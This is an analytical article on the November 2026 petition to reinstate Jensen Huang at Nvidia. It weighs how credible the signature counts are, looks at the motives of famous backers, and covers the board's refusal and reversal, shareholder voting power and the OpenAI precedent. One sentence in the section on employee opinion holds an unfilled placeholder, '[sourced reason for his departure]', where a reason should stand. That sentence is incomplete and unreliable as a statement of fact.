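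These remain allegations, and a supporter could fairly answer that they concern Nvidia's sales practices, not Huang's private life, and that removing him would not help trace any missing chips. That is a good answer to anyone who treats the affair as proof of smuggling, but a weaker argument for reinstating him during the inquiry, because he ran the company when those sales took place and would have been overseeing the staff who had to explain them.

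The directors eventually answered the security objection by citing input from senior US officials. If those officials were well informed, their input largely addresses Moolenaar's concern. But the board did not publish that input, and the organisers had asked for evidence the public could see.

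## Who signed, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

The organisers' only evidence about who had signed was what the signers had typed in. Fathima Zahra H recorded the site's counts for the four groups of signers on Saturday 14 November, and The New Indian Express recorded them again on Sunday.

| Self-reported affiliation | 14 November | Share | 15 November | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 2,980 | 6.9% | 6,667 | 5.0% |
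| Former employees | 454 | 1.1% | 1,251 | 0.9% |
| Shareholders | 24,097 | 56.0% | 72,265 | 54.2% |
| Other supporters | 15,517 | 36.0% | 53,143 | 39.9% |
| Total | 43,048 | | 133,326 | |

Both times, more than half the signers said they owned Nvidia shares, and more than a third said they had no connection to the company. Anyone who owned a single share could honestly sign as a shareholder, so that group may include a few very large investors and many people with a few hundred dollars at stake.

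The employees' share fell because only about 4% of the 90,278 names added between the two counts were in that group. This could happen if the employees were real, since they were likely to hear about the petition early from colleagues and their number is limited, while the public kept signing as the news spread. But the organisers were also deleting suspicious entries, and the share would have fallen in the same way if they had mostly deleted entries from people who falsely claimed to work at Nvidia.

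The site showed only 1,251 former employees on Sunday, which limits how many names could have come from scripts that chose affiliations at random. Such scripts would have put about a quarter of their entries in each group, so they could have added at most about 5,000 names. The figure doesn't limit how many names could have come from scripts that always chose "other supporter".

### How many were Nvidia employees?

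The number of Nvidia employees who signed mattered more than the total, because a board can ignore 100,000 strangers much more easily than it can ignore its own engineers. *Musk, Uber co-founder join call for Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, put the total at more than 158,000 by Sunday 15 November. Over 7,500 of those people described themselves as Nvidia employees, equal to 18% of the company's workforce.

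That percentage implies a workforce of about 42,000. If employees made up the same share of the 179,000 names on the counter on Monday morning, about 8,500 had signed by then, or one in five people at Nvidia. That would be an extraordinary level of support for a three-day-old campaign.

Employees made up a small share of the signers, so even a small fraction of outsiders falsely claiming to work at Nvidia could badly inflate the employee count. If one in every hundred outside signers did so, Sunday's figures would include about 1,500 false employees and some 6,000 real ones, with the real ones making up 14% of the workforce. If one in fifty did, about 3,100 would be false and the real share would be 11%. If about one in twenty-one did, all 7,500 claimed employees could be false.

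Nobody knows what share of signers lied about where they work. Most people have no reason to, but anyone who wanted to help the campaign could see which group's signatures would impress the board most, and pranksters had already been active on the site.

The figure could also be too low, because an employee who owned shares and was nervous about being identified could truthfully have signed as a shareholder.

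Several thousand Nvidia employees probably signed, somewhere between a tenth and a fifth of the workforce. A much lower number is hard to believe given the lively discussion inside the company. The names on the petition included several influential Nvidia researchers, according to MIT Technology Review, as summarised by Newsroom America, and well-known researchers would quickly hear about it if someone had signed for them.

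### What would have settled it?

The simplest check would have been to send a confirmation link to each employee's work email and count only those who clicked on it. That would have stopped almost all outsiders from posing as staff and prevented one person from signing many times as an employee. But Nvidia runs those mailboxes and could have seen who received the links. Employees who feared the board's reaction might then not have signed, and the count would have understated support among staff.

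An outside auditor could have compared the names with a staff list and published only the total. The auditor would have needed help from Nvidia, which had little reason to make the petition more credible.

As a third option, the organisers could themselves have picked 200 of the employee entries at random and asked each person for proof, such as a quick video call with a staff badge. If 150 had passed, the proportion of real employees among all the employee entries would very likely have been between 69% and 81%, which is precise enough for the purpose. People who did not reply would have made the estimate less certain, but it would still have been better than having none.

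Shareholders are harder to verify. Most small investors hold their shares through a broker, so Nvidia's register would not show their names, and few people would send a brokerage statement to an anonymous website.

None of these checks would have shown what the rest of the staff thought. The board could have found out with an anonymous survey, which would have taken less effort than arguing about a website and would also have counted the people who were glad to see Huang go.

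### Opinion inside Nvidia

The post in Nvidia's internal suggestion box is better evidence in one respect, because outsiders could not easily comment on it. It was a request for the board to consider how staff felt, and Fathima Zahra H reports that most of the more than 1,600 comments supported Huang's return. But even if each comment came from a different person, the commenters would be only about 4% of the workforce, and people with strong feelings are the most likely to comment.

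Some employees disagreed. Tom's Hardware said in a headline that "not all Nvidians support Jensen's return", but there is no count of opponents to compare with the 7,500. The website had no button for opposing his return. Employees could object in the suggestion box, but their colleagues would see them criticising a popular founder while his friends were trying to bring him back. Employees who objected there on 13 November were working for Huang again ten days later.

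Employees had good reasons to take either side. An engineer who had joined because of Huang might have feared for the company's future and for the value of any Nvidia shares the family held. But [sourced reason for his departure] raised a question of fairness that affected staff more than anyone else.

It is hard to tell what the four in five employees who did not sign thought of Huang's return. Some must have opposed it, but others were cautious or busy, or thought petitions were pointless. It would be wrong to count them all as opponents, or to treat the signers as speaking for the whole company.

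### The well-known signers

Press coverage focused on the famous signatories. The Straits Times lists Tim Sweeney, the founder of Epic Games, and Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator. Fathima Zahra H adds Amjad Masad of the software company Replit, Aidan Gomez of the AI developer Cohere, and Yi He, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

Anyone could type a famous name into the form, as the false entry in the businesswoman's name had shown, so Tom's Hardware was right to say that Sweeney was "ostensibly" among the signers. Still, these entries are more likely to be genuine than most, because a chief executive who saw himself falsely named in newspapers around the world could deny it in one post.

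Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick gave his reasons, writing that Huang had erred but that nothing he had done "rises to the bar of separating him from his company". Like the supporter who suggested a reprimand, Kalanick disputed only the penalty. He is not a neutral judge of such cases, because investors pressured him into resigning as Uber's chief executive in 2017. He also called Nvidia Huang's company, but its shareholders own it, even though Huang co-founded it.

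Many technology executives also had money at stake. Under Huang, Nvidia became such an important investor in startups and data centres that people called it "the central bank of AI", according to The Straits Times. Founders who hoped for Nvidia's chips or investment had a reason to support Huang publicly in case he returned. They may still have been sincere, since people often come to admire someone who has helped them, but their support is weaker evidence about what was good for Nvidia.

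### Did Elon Musk sign?

Several news organisations list Musk as a signer, including TechCrunch (as reported by Inquisitr) and Al Jazeera (as reported by EconoTimes). Others were more careful. *Musk endorses purported move to reinstate Jensen Huang at Nvidia* (webindia123, 2026) called the petition "purported", and *Elon Musk backs petition seeking Jensen Huang's Nvidia return* (Hindustan Times, 2026) noted that Musk had not clarified whether he meant a petition involving Nvidia employees.

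The careful outlets were right, because he had not named a website or said that he had finished signing. Fathima Zahra H presents a different post as his confirmation. That post contains only the word "Jensen" and a link, and its ID number shows that he posted it at about 05:51 UTC on 13 November. This was about 15 hours before he mentioned a petition, so the post is not evidence that he signed.

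Musk very probably signed Stand with Jensen. The site listed his name, and he had publicly announced that he was signing something of exactly this kind. Each piece of evidence is weak alone, and even together they could be explained by a prankster who added his name after reading the post. But Musk kept posting about Nvidia that weekend while headlines everywhere called him a signer, and there is no sign that he objected. His support for Huang's reinstatement is certain in any case, and that support made news much more than one entry among 179,000 did.

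### Musk's handshake argument

Musk's Saturday post about handshake deals added a business argument that the open letter had not made. According to AsiaOne's *Musk says Nvidia will lose 'critical' deals without Jensen Huang* (2026), he called the deals at risk "critical" and wrote that Huang had driven the supply chain "brilliantly".

Ruchica S explains in *Why Does Elon Musk Want Jensen Huang Back at Nvidia?* that Nvidia designs its most advanced chips but relies on companies such as TSMC and Samsung to manufacture them. It buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Nvidia has to reserve capacity long before a finished system reaches a customer. If a supplier had promised some of that capacity to Huang personally, with nothing in writing, the supplier could sell it to a rival after he left.

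Bilanz's *Die Gefahr von Jensen Huangs Handschlagabkommen bei Nvidia* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal column by Tim Higgins, gives this some support. It says that Huang himself used to praise his deals without contracts. So Musk did not make the practice up, but he named no deal that was in danger.

Nvidia's disclosures suggest otherwise. According to Ruchica S, the company said in July that its supply and capacity commitments had risen from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter. A later Tom's Hardware headline, *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*, reported another rise of nearly $250 billion. Companies do not normally report obligations that large to investors on the basis of informal agreements, so written contracts almost certainly cover a large part of Nvidia's supply.

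Those commitments only partly refute Musk. They show what Nvidia has agreed to pay for, but not how a supplier would treat the company in a shortage, when two customers want the same production line and the contract leaves room for discretion. Personal trust could matter a good deal then. However, suppliers also had a strong reason to stay on good terms with whoever ran Nvidia, because few other customers could place orders that large. Some informal favours might well have disappeared with Huang, but a collapse in supply was unlikely.

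The argument is also awkward for Huang's supporters. If vital deals depend on one man's handshake, Nvidia will lose them whenever he retires or falls ill, and Huang let that happen. Higgins considers the handshakes more worrying for investors than the affairs or the alleged espionage. A board that believed Musk's claim might have wanted Huang back long enough to get the deals in writing. That would be a good reason for a temporary return, but not for leaving the company as dependent on him as before.

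Tesla, SpaceX and Musk's AI company xAI all depend on Nvidia's processors, and Ruchica S describes him as "an interested witness" whose companies could suffer if Nvidia lost access to supplies. Musk has dealt with Nvidia since at least 2016, when Huang personally delivered its first DGX-1, an early AI supercomputer, to Musk and OpenAI. As a very large buyer, Musk knows how Huang treated customers, but his claim was about Nvidia's agreements with its suppliers, which he is less well placed to know about.

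Higgins makes the same point about other influential people who wanted Huang back. They were showing loyalty to someone who could once decide how fast their companies grew, but they were also acting in their own interest. Musk was also open to hiring Huang himself. When a user on X suggested it, he replied, "That would be an honor," according to webindia123.

### The open-source supporters

Another group of signers worried less about Nvidia's suppliers than about who would control AI. MIT Technology Review, as summarised by Newsroom America, found that many prominent supporters held senior posts at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, or at the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. They shared an interest in open-source AI, meaning models that people can download and run without going through a large technology company.

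People in this field often use the narrower term "open-weight". A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and adapt the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models.

Huang had become the most powerful defender of open models in Washington. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his first post on X, on 24 July 2026, shared an open letter signed by 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. The letter asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter, which did not mention China, came four days after reports that the Trump administration was again considering a ban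 on Chinese models. Hugging Face also signed, so its leaders were already Huang's allies when they backed his return.

Signers of the July letter argued that restricting open models would make the United States lose its lead in AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the original list, which made it look like a dispute between companies that sell closed models and everyone else. But within a day the list had doubled to 50 signers, including OpenAI and Google, according to *Nvidia Rallied the Industry Behind Open Weights. Then OpenAI Joined Anyway*. Evidently, some companies agreed with Huang about open models without depending on them.

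Nvidia had commercial reasons to support open models. Lambert (2026) explains in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that if a handful of companies dominate AI, each will be rich enough to design its own chips and buy fewer from Nvidia. Open models spread the work among many smaller customers, who have to buy their chips. The company's interest in open models would therefore have outlasted Huang's time as chief executive.

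But Lambert, who works on open models himself, still expected the money to dry up. He saw Nvidia's generous funding as the kind of ambitious bet that a founder can make, and thought a company in crisis would concentrate on delivering chips. The Financial Times similarly reported that Huang's departure could weaken open models and strengthen the companies that sell closed ones, according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The worry is plausible, because a new chief executive could have cut a programme with distant benefits without immediately hurting sales. But it did not follow that Huang had to come back, and Lambert himself chose the subtitle "It's time to rebuild."

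Like Musk, the open-source supporters had both principled and financial motives. They argued that everyone else would be worse off if a few powerful companies controlled AI, a serious concern that many people with no money in the industry share. MIT Technology Review pointed out that many of these supporters are also venture capitalists, who stand to profit when startups can build on cheap models without paying the large companies.

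Neither concern has much to do with due process. Accounts of the open letter do not mention open models, so these signers endorsed an argument about fairness while also wanting an ally back in a policy dispute. An opponent of Huang's policies could have used the same scandal to get rid of him. The Straits Times notes that Huang had fought constraints on the AI race and clashed over them with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

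Research by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that came out the week Huang resigned suggested that Chinese AI companies had far more access to Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips than earlier estimates had indicated, MIT Technology Review reported. The finding is uncomfortable for the American startups that wanted Huang back. They rely on free open models, and the most powerful and popular of these come from China. If DePue is right, those models may owe a good deal to chips that Nvidia made under Huang and that US export controls were supposed to keep out of Chinese hands.

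## How did Nvidia's board respond?

Nvidia's directors said nothing publicly about the petition for its first four days. On Tuesday 17 November they ruled out reinstating Huang. The following Monday, after President Trump had come out in support of him, they announced that Huang was back as chief executive.

### The investors' letter

On Friday 13 November, Brad Gerstner posted the letter that he and Gavin Baker had signed, about three hours after Musk backed the petition, judging by the two posts' ID numbers. Gerstner runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, and Baker founded another, Atreides Management. According to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia board urged to consider ‘potential return of Jensen Huang’* (2026), which reprints a CNBC report, the two firms disclosed about $2.13 billion of Nvidia shares at the end of June.

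Those figures come from SEC filings, so the directors knew they were hearing from real shareholders. No one could be sure that the 72,265 people who had called themselves shareholders on the website by Sunday owned any stock. Still, $2.13 billion is only about 0.05% of a company worth around $4 trillion.

Gerstner and Baker asked for less than the petition did. They wanted "a slow, measured, and deliberate process", expected Kress to lead Nvidia capably in the meantime, and did not call for Huang's immediate reinstatement. ifeng's *英伟达两大股东公开信呼吁审慎决定领导层* (2026) includes a longer extract in Chinese, in which they accepted that the board could decide against Huang once it had established all the facts, but objected to replacing him before then.

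The directors would have given up almost nothing by granting this, since they already had an interim chief executive and needed time for a search anyway.

Accounts conflicted over the weekend about whether Huang might return. Lilly wrote on Monday morning of reports that he might, while Newsweek, citing Reuters, reported the same day that the directors were not considering it. Both could be true, because Huang could be interested in returning even if the board was not interested in having him back. According to Hanson, one of his allies told the Financial Times that they were rallying technology leaders to press the board and seek the White House's support. Dan Ives, a Wall Street analyst and one of Nvidia's best-known enthusiasts, saw "no chance" of a return.

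### The refusal on 17 November

Huang posted his offer on X at about 8:20 a.m. California time, judging by the post's ID number. If the board decided his return was best for shareholders, employees, the company and America, he wrote, "I would be honored to answer these calls and return as CEO." The phrase "these calls" was his closest reference to the petition. He also described an "outpouring" of support from employees, investors and business partners, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026).

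Huang asked for less than his supporters, who called in their open letter for his reinstatement unless the board could show that his departure served the company. He offered to return only if the directors concluded that he should, and he did not ask to run Nvidia while the investigation continued.

The board rejected the petition within about six hours. Opening the quarterly earnings call with financial analysts, Harvey Jones said the board had "unanimously accepted his resignation and does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". He said Huang had resigned voluntarily after the disclosure of private behaviour that did not fit Nvidia's "code of conduct, standards, and cultural norms".

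Anadolu Agency's *Nvidia board rules out reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026) reports that Jones then said Nvidia would take no questions on the circumstances of the resignation or on the investigation, and that the board would "communicate further when appropriate". Eight analysts asked questions for roughly 20 minutes, and none mentioned Huang by name. Analysts need companies to keep talking to them, which may be why none asked about the excluded topics.

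The directors' stated reason was a breach of company standards, not espionage. Two days earlier, George and his co-authors had published a different account, in an article whose summary says that the board "woke up to a national security problem" it had neglected. Jones did not say this, but security clearly concerned the directors. He told the analysts that the next chief executive would have to navigate "national security dynamics" as well as advanced chips. A few hours before the call, Nvidia had announced a permanent board committee on national security and export controls, chaired by the director Suzanne Nora Johnson.

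Jones's wording also left the directors some room to reconsider, because "does not intend" described only the board's plans that day. The Straits Times wrote that the refusal had put the matter to rest "for now".

### What the board said about the petition

Jones did not mention the petition, the open letter or the signatures in the remarks that Hanson, The Straits Times and Anadolu Agency quote from the call. Hanson called Jones's statement the board's first public response to the campaign. The timing supports that description, but Jones did not present the statement as a reply to anyone. Nvidia's written earnings statement did not mention Huang's departure.

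The directors must have known about the petition, which had been in headlines around the world for three days. A board that has accepted a resignation does not usually need to say that it will not reverse the decision, so Jones was probably responding to somebody. But that could have been Huang, who had made his offer that morning, or Trump, who had spoken in favour of a return the day before, rather than the petitioners.

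On Tuesday, the board refused to reinstate Huang, although the petition had passed 179,000 signatures on Monday. Thousands of the signers said they worked at Nvidia. It is unclear how much weight the directors gave the petition.

One exchange on the call hints that staff opinion mattered. When Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked about keeping talented employees during the transition, Kress answered that Nvidia would take care of them "to make sure that they are safe". Her answer could reflect a fear of losing engineers, but almost any company whose founder had just left would say something similar.

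### The other pressures that week

Trump first backed Tim Cook of Apple to replace Huang, writing on the day Nvidia announced the resignation that "there is only one man to take his place". On Monday 16 November he told reporters that Huang had "learned a big lesson" and that he would not mind seeing him reinstated.

The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called for a wholesale clean-out at Nvidia, according to The Straits Times, which described the disagreement as a surprising split in the administration. A clean-out would presumably have meant hiring a successor from outside the company. Jones did not commit to that, saying the board would consider internal and external candidates. Because Bessent was demanding new leadership and the president had merely not objected to Huang, the directors could refuse Huang on Tuesday without openly defying the White House.

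Congress gave the board a reason to refuse. Huang had agreed to an interview with House committees on 1 December, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was to follow the next day. The chairmen of three committees said they looked forward to hearing about the two men's roles "in a potential breach of our national security". Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, also wanted Huang to testify. If the board had reinstated Huang on the 17th, he would have been speaking for Nvidia again when he answered their questions.

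The quarterly results also made it easier for the board to refuse. Nvidia reported record revenue of $115.8 billion, but the quarter ended on 25 October, before the scandal began, so that figure is weak evidence of how the company would do without Huang. The forecast is more useful because Kress presented it after Huang had left. She expected revenue of $130 billion in the next quarter, and Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the following year from 70% to about 75%. The shares rose 5.2% in after-hours trading.

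### The reversal

But Nvidia's shares fell sharply later in the week, and on Sunday 22 November the directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, according to Kahl's *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal* (2026). Nvidia announced the decision on Monday morning.

On Sunday, Trump posted that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang because "it would be the best thing for the Company" (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). After the announcement, he told CNBC that he had been speaking to the board "directly and indirectly". The news site Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that he had dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang, according to *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers* (The Business Times, 2026). Asked about that report, Trump would not say whether he had called in, but said, "Basically, I was represented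 at the board" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

Trump very likely influenced the decision. Nvidia said the board had received input from senior levels of the government, and Semafor's sources described direct lobbying. Trump called his own intervention "very important", but his word alone would be weak evidence because he likes to take credit. The directors have acknowledged only the government's input on national security, not any wish of the president's.

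Nvidia's share price also jumped. Huamani and Madhani report that the shares opened on Monday at $165.57, up 33%, which means they had closed on Friday at about $124. They had reached $239.24 in October, so the company had lost almost half its value in a month. Huang's absence was not the only reason for the fall, because investors were also worried about investigations into smuggled chips and about AI companies in general. Monday's jump is clearer evidence of his effect on the price, because it followed a single piece of news. If Altimeter still held its 9.4 million shares, they were worth about $390 million more at Monday's opening than at Friday's close.

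The number of signatures, by contrast, hardly changed. It was probably near 200,000 when the board refused, and it had only just passed that figure when the organisers issued their ultimatum on 22 November. Growth in signatures therefore cannot easily explain why the directors changed their answer in five days. The ultimatum probably came too late to matter, since it was issued on the day Kahl gives for the vote and set a deadline at the end of the month.

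The campaign could still have influenced the board through Trump. Huang's allies had planned from the start to enlist the White House, and a long list of famous supporters made his return easier for a president to defend. CNBC reported that Musk was expected to join Trump in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November for a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Musk could have used the trip to urge Trump in person to support Huang's return, though it isn't known whether he did.

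*5 reasons Nvidia changed its mind about Jensen Huang* (Scribner, 2026) lists a backlash from Silicon Valley, which included the petition, alongside Trump, the falling share price, the difficulty of replacing a founder, and a compromise that kept the investigation going. The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* puts more weight on Trump. Shareholders and thousands of employees had demanded Huang's return, but in its account Trump created the conditions for it. The order of events fits this account better than one in which the board gave in to the petition.

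Supporters continued to protest publicly after the refusal. On Friday 20 November, Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, wrote that everyone in tech thought the board had made a huge mistake, "Except the board. But they are not in tech." (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Graham was wrong about at least one director, since Jones had run a company that makes chip-design software.

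### The government's assurance

Official advice from the Trump administration reassured the directors about national security, but Trump was campaigning for Huang's return. He said Attorney General Todd Blanche had confirmed that the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

That is good news for Huang, but the directors also had to ask whether anyone could exploit him. Earlier in November, Blanche had said that the Justice Department had not determined whether the businesswoman was a spy. The department was also criminally investigating possible export violations involving Megaspeed. The board therefore said it was confident about the risk while the government was still investigating both the woman and the company. Officials may have told the directors more in private than Blanche said in public.

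### Was the board weak or realistic?

Ives, who had seen no chance of a return, now said the board "had no choice but to bring him back". Kahn's *Incompetent or pragmatic?* (2026) reports that some corporate governance experts called the decision incompetent, while others thought the directors had little choice. One expert saw a "lack of courage", according to CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said*. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, who has studied boards for five decades, had never seen a weaker one, according to the summary of Tian's article.

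The share price supports the realists. Directors are supposed to look after shareholders, who had just shown clearly how much they thought Huang was worth. But the directors could have foreseen much of this on 11 November, when they accepted his resignation with no permanent successor ready. Kahl makes the better criticism that a board should never have let the company become so identified with one man that it could offer investors no credible alternative. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, was more concerned about Trump. She told The Business Times that his role was in keeping with the administration's "penchant for interfering directly with corporate management decisions".

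Gerstner and Baker had asked the directors to wait for the facts. The directors decided twice without those facts, first against Huang and then for him. The second decision was the result Gerstner and Baker had wanted to keep possible.

### What became of the three demands

On 17 November the board refused to reinstate Huang during the investigation, but it reinstated him six days later. This went a little further than the open letter had asked. The letter presented his return as lasting for the inquiry, but Nvidia announced no time limit and did not make his job depend on the investigators' findings.

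The organisers got part of the fair hearing they wanted, since the directors met Huang before they voted. But those meetings helped the directors decide whether to take him back, while the hearing requested in the letter was meant to help establish whether he should have lost the job at all. Nvidia did not say whether the directors had also heard from employees who might have been affected by his conduct, and the process may not have been fair if they heard only from Huang.

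The demand for a public decision backed by evidence remains largely unmet. Jones gave a reason for the resignation on the 17th, and Nvidia gave reasons for the reinstatement on the 23rd, but the company published no evidence for either. Jones's explanation was about behaviour that fell short of the code of conduct, while the reasons for the reinstatement covered candour, ability and national security and did not mention the code. An outsider cannot tell whether the directors had decided that the conduct was less serious than they first thought, had forgiven it, or simply thought Nvidia needed Huang too much to lose him.

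Most of the organisers' later demands were not met either. Huang's return ended the search for a successor, but Nvidia announced no new directors elected by shareholders, and Jones stayed on as chair. The announcement did not mention the petition. Huang again came closest to acknowledging it when he thanked employees, shareholders and industry leaders for their "extraordinary support".

### The inquiries after his return

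When Nvidia reinstated Huang, it did not say when the independent directors' investigation would end or promise to publish the result. It is also recruiting for the new post of chief compliance officer, who will report to a committee of directors. This is sensible because someone who checks on the chief executive should not depend on him.

Huang gave his House interview under oath on 1 December, before the leaders of the Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China. The committees published the transcript three days later (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). The Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026) reports that he told the lawmakers he did not think the businesswoman was a spy. He may well have believed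 this, but his belief does not establish whom she worked for.

NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) counts the phrase more than once for every two pages of the 253-page transcript. Lawyers commonly advise witnesses not to guess under oath, so the number does not show that Huang was hiding anything. But the organisers had said that he deserved a chance to give his side, and he left much of it untold. NPR described his public Senate hearing on 3 December as "blistering".

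Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, responded to the reinstatement by promising that Democrats would use their "full power" to investigate any wrongdoing by Huang, other Nvidia executives or the administration. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December about keeping advanced chips out of China. According to the New York Times, as relayed by Ya Libnan, his department began the investigation of Megaspeed, which moved to the Justice Department in 2025 after a lawyer for Nvidia contacted a senior Commerce official.

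## Why could the petition not force a return?

Nvidia's directors appoint its chief executive, and a petition could not override their decision, however many people signed it. Nvidia is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law directors manage a company or supervise the people who do. Shareholders elect the directors. Fathima Zahra H pointed out when the open letter had 43,000 signatures that it was not binding, and this was still true at 200,000.

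Nvidia's directors owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders. A director who believed that Huang's return would harm the company had a duty to vote against it, however popular it was. Shareholders can sue directors who neglect their duties, but Delaware judges rarely overturn a business decision made honestly and with reasonable care. A judge would be very unlikely to order a board to rehire anyone.

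In its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), sent out before the June meeting, Nvidia promises to pass shareholders' messages to a committee of directors for "serious consideration", but the directors can seriously consider a message without acting on it.

### What shareholders can do

Shareholders cannot appoint a chief executive themselves. If the board refuses to appoint the person they want, shareholders have to persuade the directors or replace enough of them. Nvidia's notice gives the rules and dates for 2027.

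| Route | Who can use it | When | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote against a director | Any shareholder | Annual meeting, probably June 2027 | A director with more votes against than for must offer to resign |
| Nominate directors on Nvidia's own ballot | Up to 20 holders who together have owned 3% for three years | 24 February to 26 March 2027 | Two candidates at most, on a board of eleven |
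| Nominate directors independently | Any shareholder who meets the bylaws' requirements | 24 February to 26 March 2027 | Could replace the whole board |
| Call a special meeting | Holders who have owned 15% for a year | When the bylaws' timing rules allow | A vote before the next annual meeting |
| Submit a proposal for Nvidia's ballot | Shareholders who meet SEC rules | By 12 January 2027 | Usually an advisory vote |

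All of Nvidia's directors stand for election every year, which helps dissatisfied shareholders, because at some companies only a third of the seats come up at a time. But a director who loses the vote does not necessarily leave. He must offer to resign, and the other directors then have 90 days to decide whether to accept and to explain their decision. Shareholders can be surer of removing a director if they nominate a rival, because the candidates with the most votes then win.

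Independent nominations are the only route in the table that could replace a majority of the board at an annual meeting, but they are expensive because the challengers have to run their own campaign for votes. Shareholders can nominate only two candidates on Nvidia's own ballot, one fewer than the three new directors the organisers of Stand with Jensen later demanded.

A special meeting would have been quicker than waiting until June, but calling one required 15% of Nvidia's shares. That is about 3.6 billion shares, worth some $600 billion at the price on the morning of Huang's return. BlackRock and Vanguard, the two largest shareholders, together held 14.74% in March, just short of the threshold. Other shareholders have shown little interest in making such meetings easier to call. A proposal from one of them to drop the one-year holding rule won 6.80% of the vote, according to *Special shareholder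 meeting at NVIDIA CORPORATION*, a page from PRI, an investor network that promotes responsible investment.

None of these routes could realistically have brought Huang back within twelve days. They mattered in November only if the directors were already worried about the following June.

### How many votes did the signers have?

By Sunday 15 November, 72,265 people had signed the petition as shareholders. The website did not report how many shares they owned. Suppose that all of them were telling the truth and that each owned 100 shares, worth about $16,600 when Huang returned. Together they would have had:

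72,265 × 100 = 7,226,500 shares

Nvidia had 24,220,525,225 shares outstanding on 27 April 2026, each carrying one vote. The signers' part of the total would be:

7,226,500 ÷ 24,220,525,225 ≈ 0.03%

The share count changes a little over the year, but not enough to affect the result. Even if each signer owned 1,000 shares, together they would have only 0.3% of the votes. To call a special meeting on their own, each signer would have needed about 50,000 shares on average, worth more than $8 million.

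In March, Nvidia listed Huang's stake as 870.6 million shares, or 3.58% of the company, which is 120 times the signers' total in this example. BlackRock had 7.43% and Vanguard 7.31%. Harvey Jones, the chair who announced the board's refusal, owned 7.0 million shares, so he had nearly as many votes as all 72,265 signers together would have had.

Huang was better placed than his supporters to challenge the board. He had led the company since 1993, and his stake was above the 3% needed to nominate two directors on Nvidia's ballot. But he and his wife share control of about 90% of those shares through family trusts, companies and a foundation, so he may have needed her agreement.

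### The OpenAI precedent

According to EconoTimes, Reuters cited OpenAI as a case in which a board did give way. The company reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023 after employees and investors opposed his removal.

OpenAI's directors fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. Over the weekend, talks about his return failed, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research team at Microsoft. On Monday, OpenAI's staff published a letter demanding that the directors reinstate both men and then resign. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it. They warned that they might join the new Microsoft team, and wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. By late on Tuesday 21 November, Altman had a deal to return.

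That letter had no legal force either. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and neither the staff nor Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, could vote out its directors. OpenAI's employees had even less formal power over their board than Nvidia's shareholders had over theirs. But if the employees had left, OpenAI would have had almost no staff.

Accounts of the Nvidia letter list its demands but mention no threat to resign. A much smaller share of employees also signed it than at OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Colette Kress's leadership under strain as 10,000 ‘employees’ seek Jensen Huang's return* (2026) gives the highest figure, 10,000, from 20 November. Even if all of them worked at Nvidia, they were about 24% of the workforce. Almost 38,000 employees would have had to sign to match the share at OpenAI.

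They also had nowhere to take that many people. Microsoft had to find room for only 770 OpenAI employees. It already had rights to OpenAI's technology and ran the computers that trained its models, so the team could have resumed its work fairly quickly. Engineers who left Nvidia could not have taken its chip designs or reserved factory capacity with them.

The reasons for the two exits also affected how easily staff could rally. OpenAI's directors accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no examples, and he admitted nothing, so his employees could easily believe he had done nothing serious. Jones gave Nvidia's staff a similar reason on 18 November, according to Tian and his co-authors. But by then Huang had publicly accepted that he had fallen short of the company's standards, so employees who wanted him back could hardly argue that the board had invented the problem.

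OpenAI's board was also divided. Four of its six directors had removed Altman, and the other two were Altman and Brockman. By Monday one of the four, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had said he regretted his part in the removal and had signed the staff's letter. Nvidia's directors were unanimous both when they accepted Huang's resignation and when they reversed themselves. None dissented in public, so the petitioners had no ally on the board.

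Investors also put more pressure on OpenAI than on Nvidia. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, was offering to hire away its staff. Gerstner and Baker urged Nvidia's board to search slowly and keep open the possibility of Huang's return, but they did not demand that he return, and their firms owned a tiny part of the company. As far as is known, BlackRock and Vanguard did not publicly take a side.

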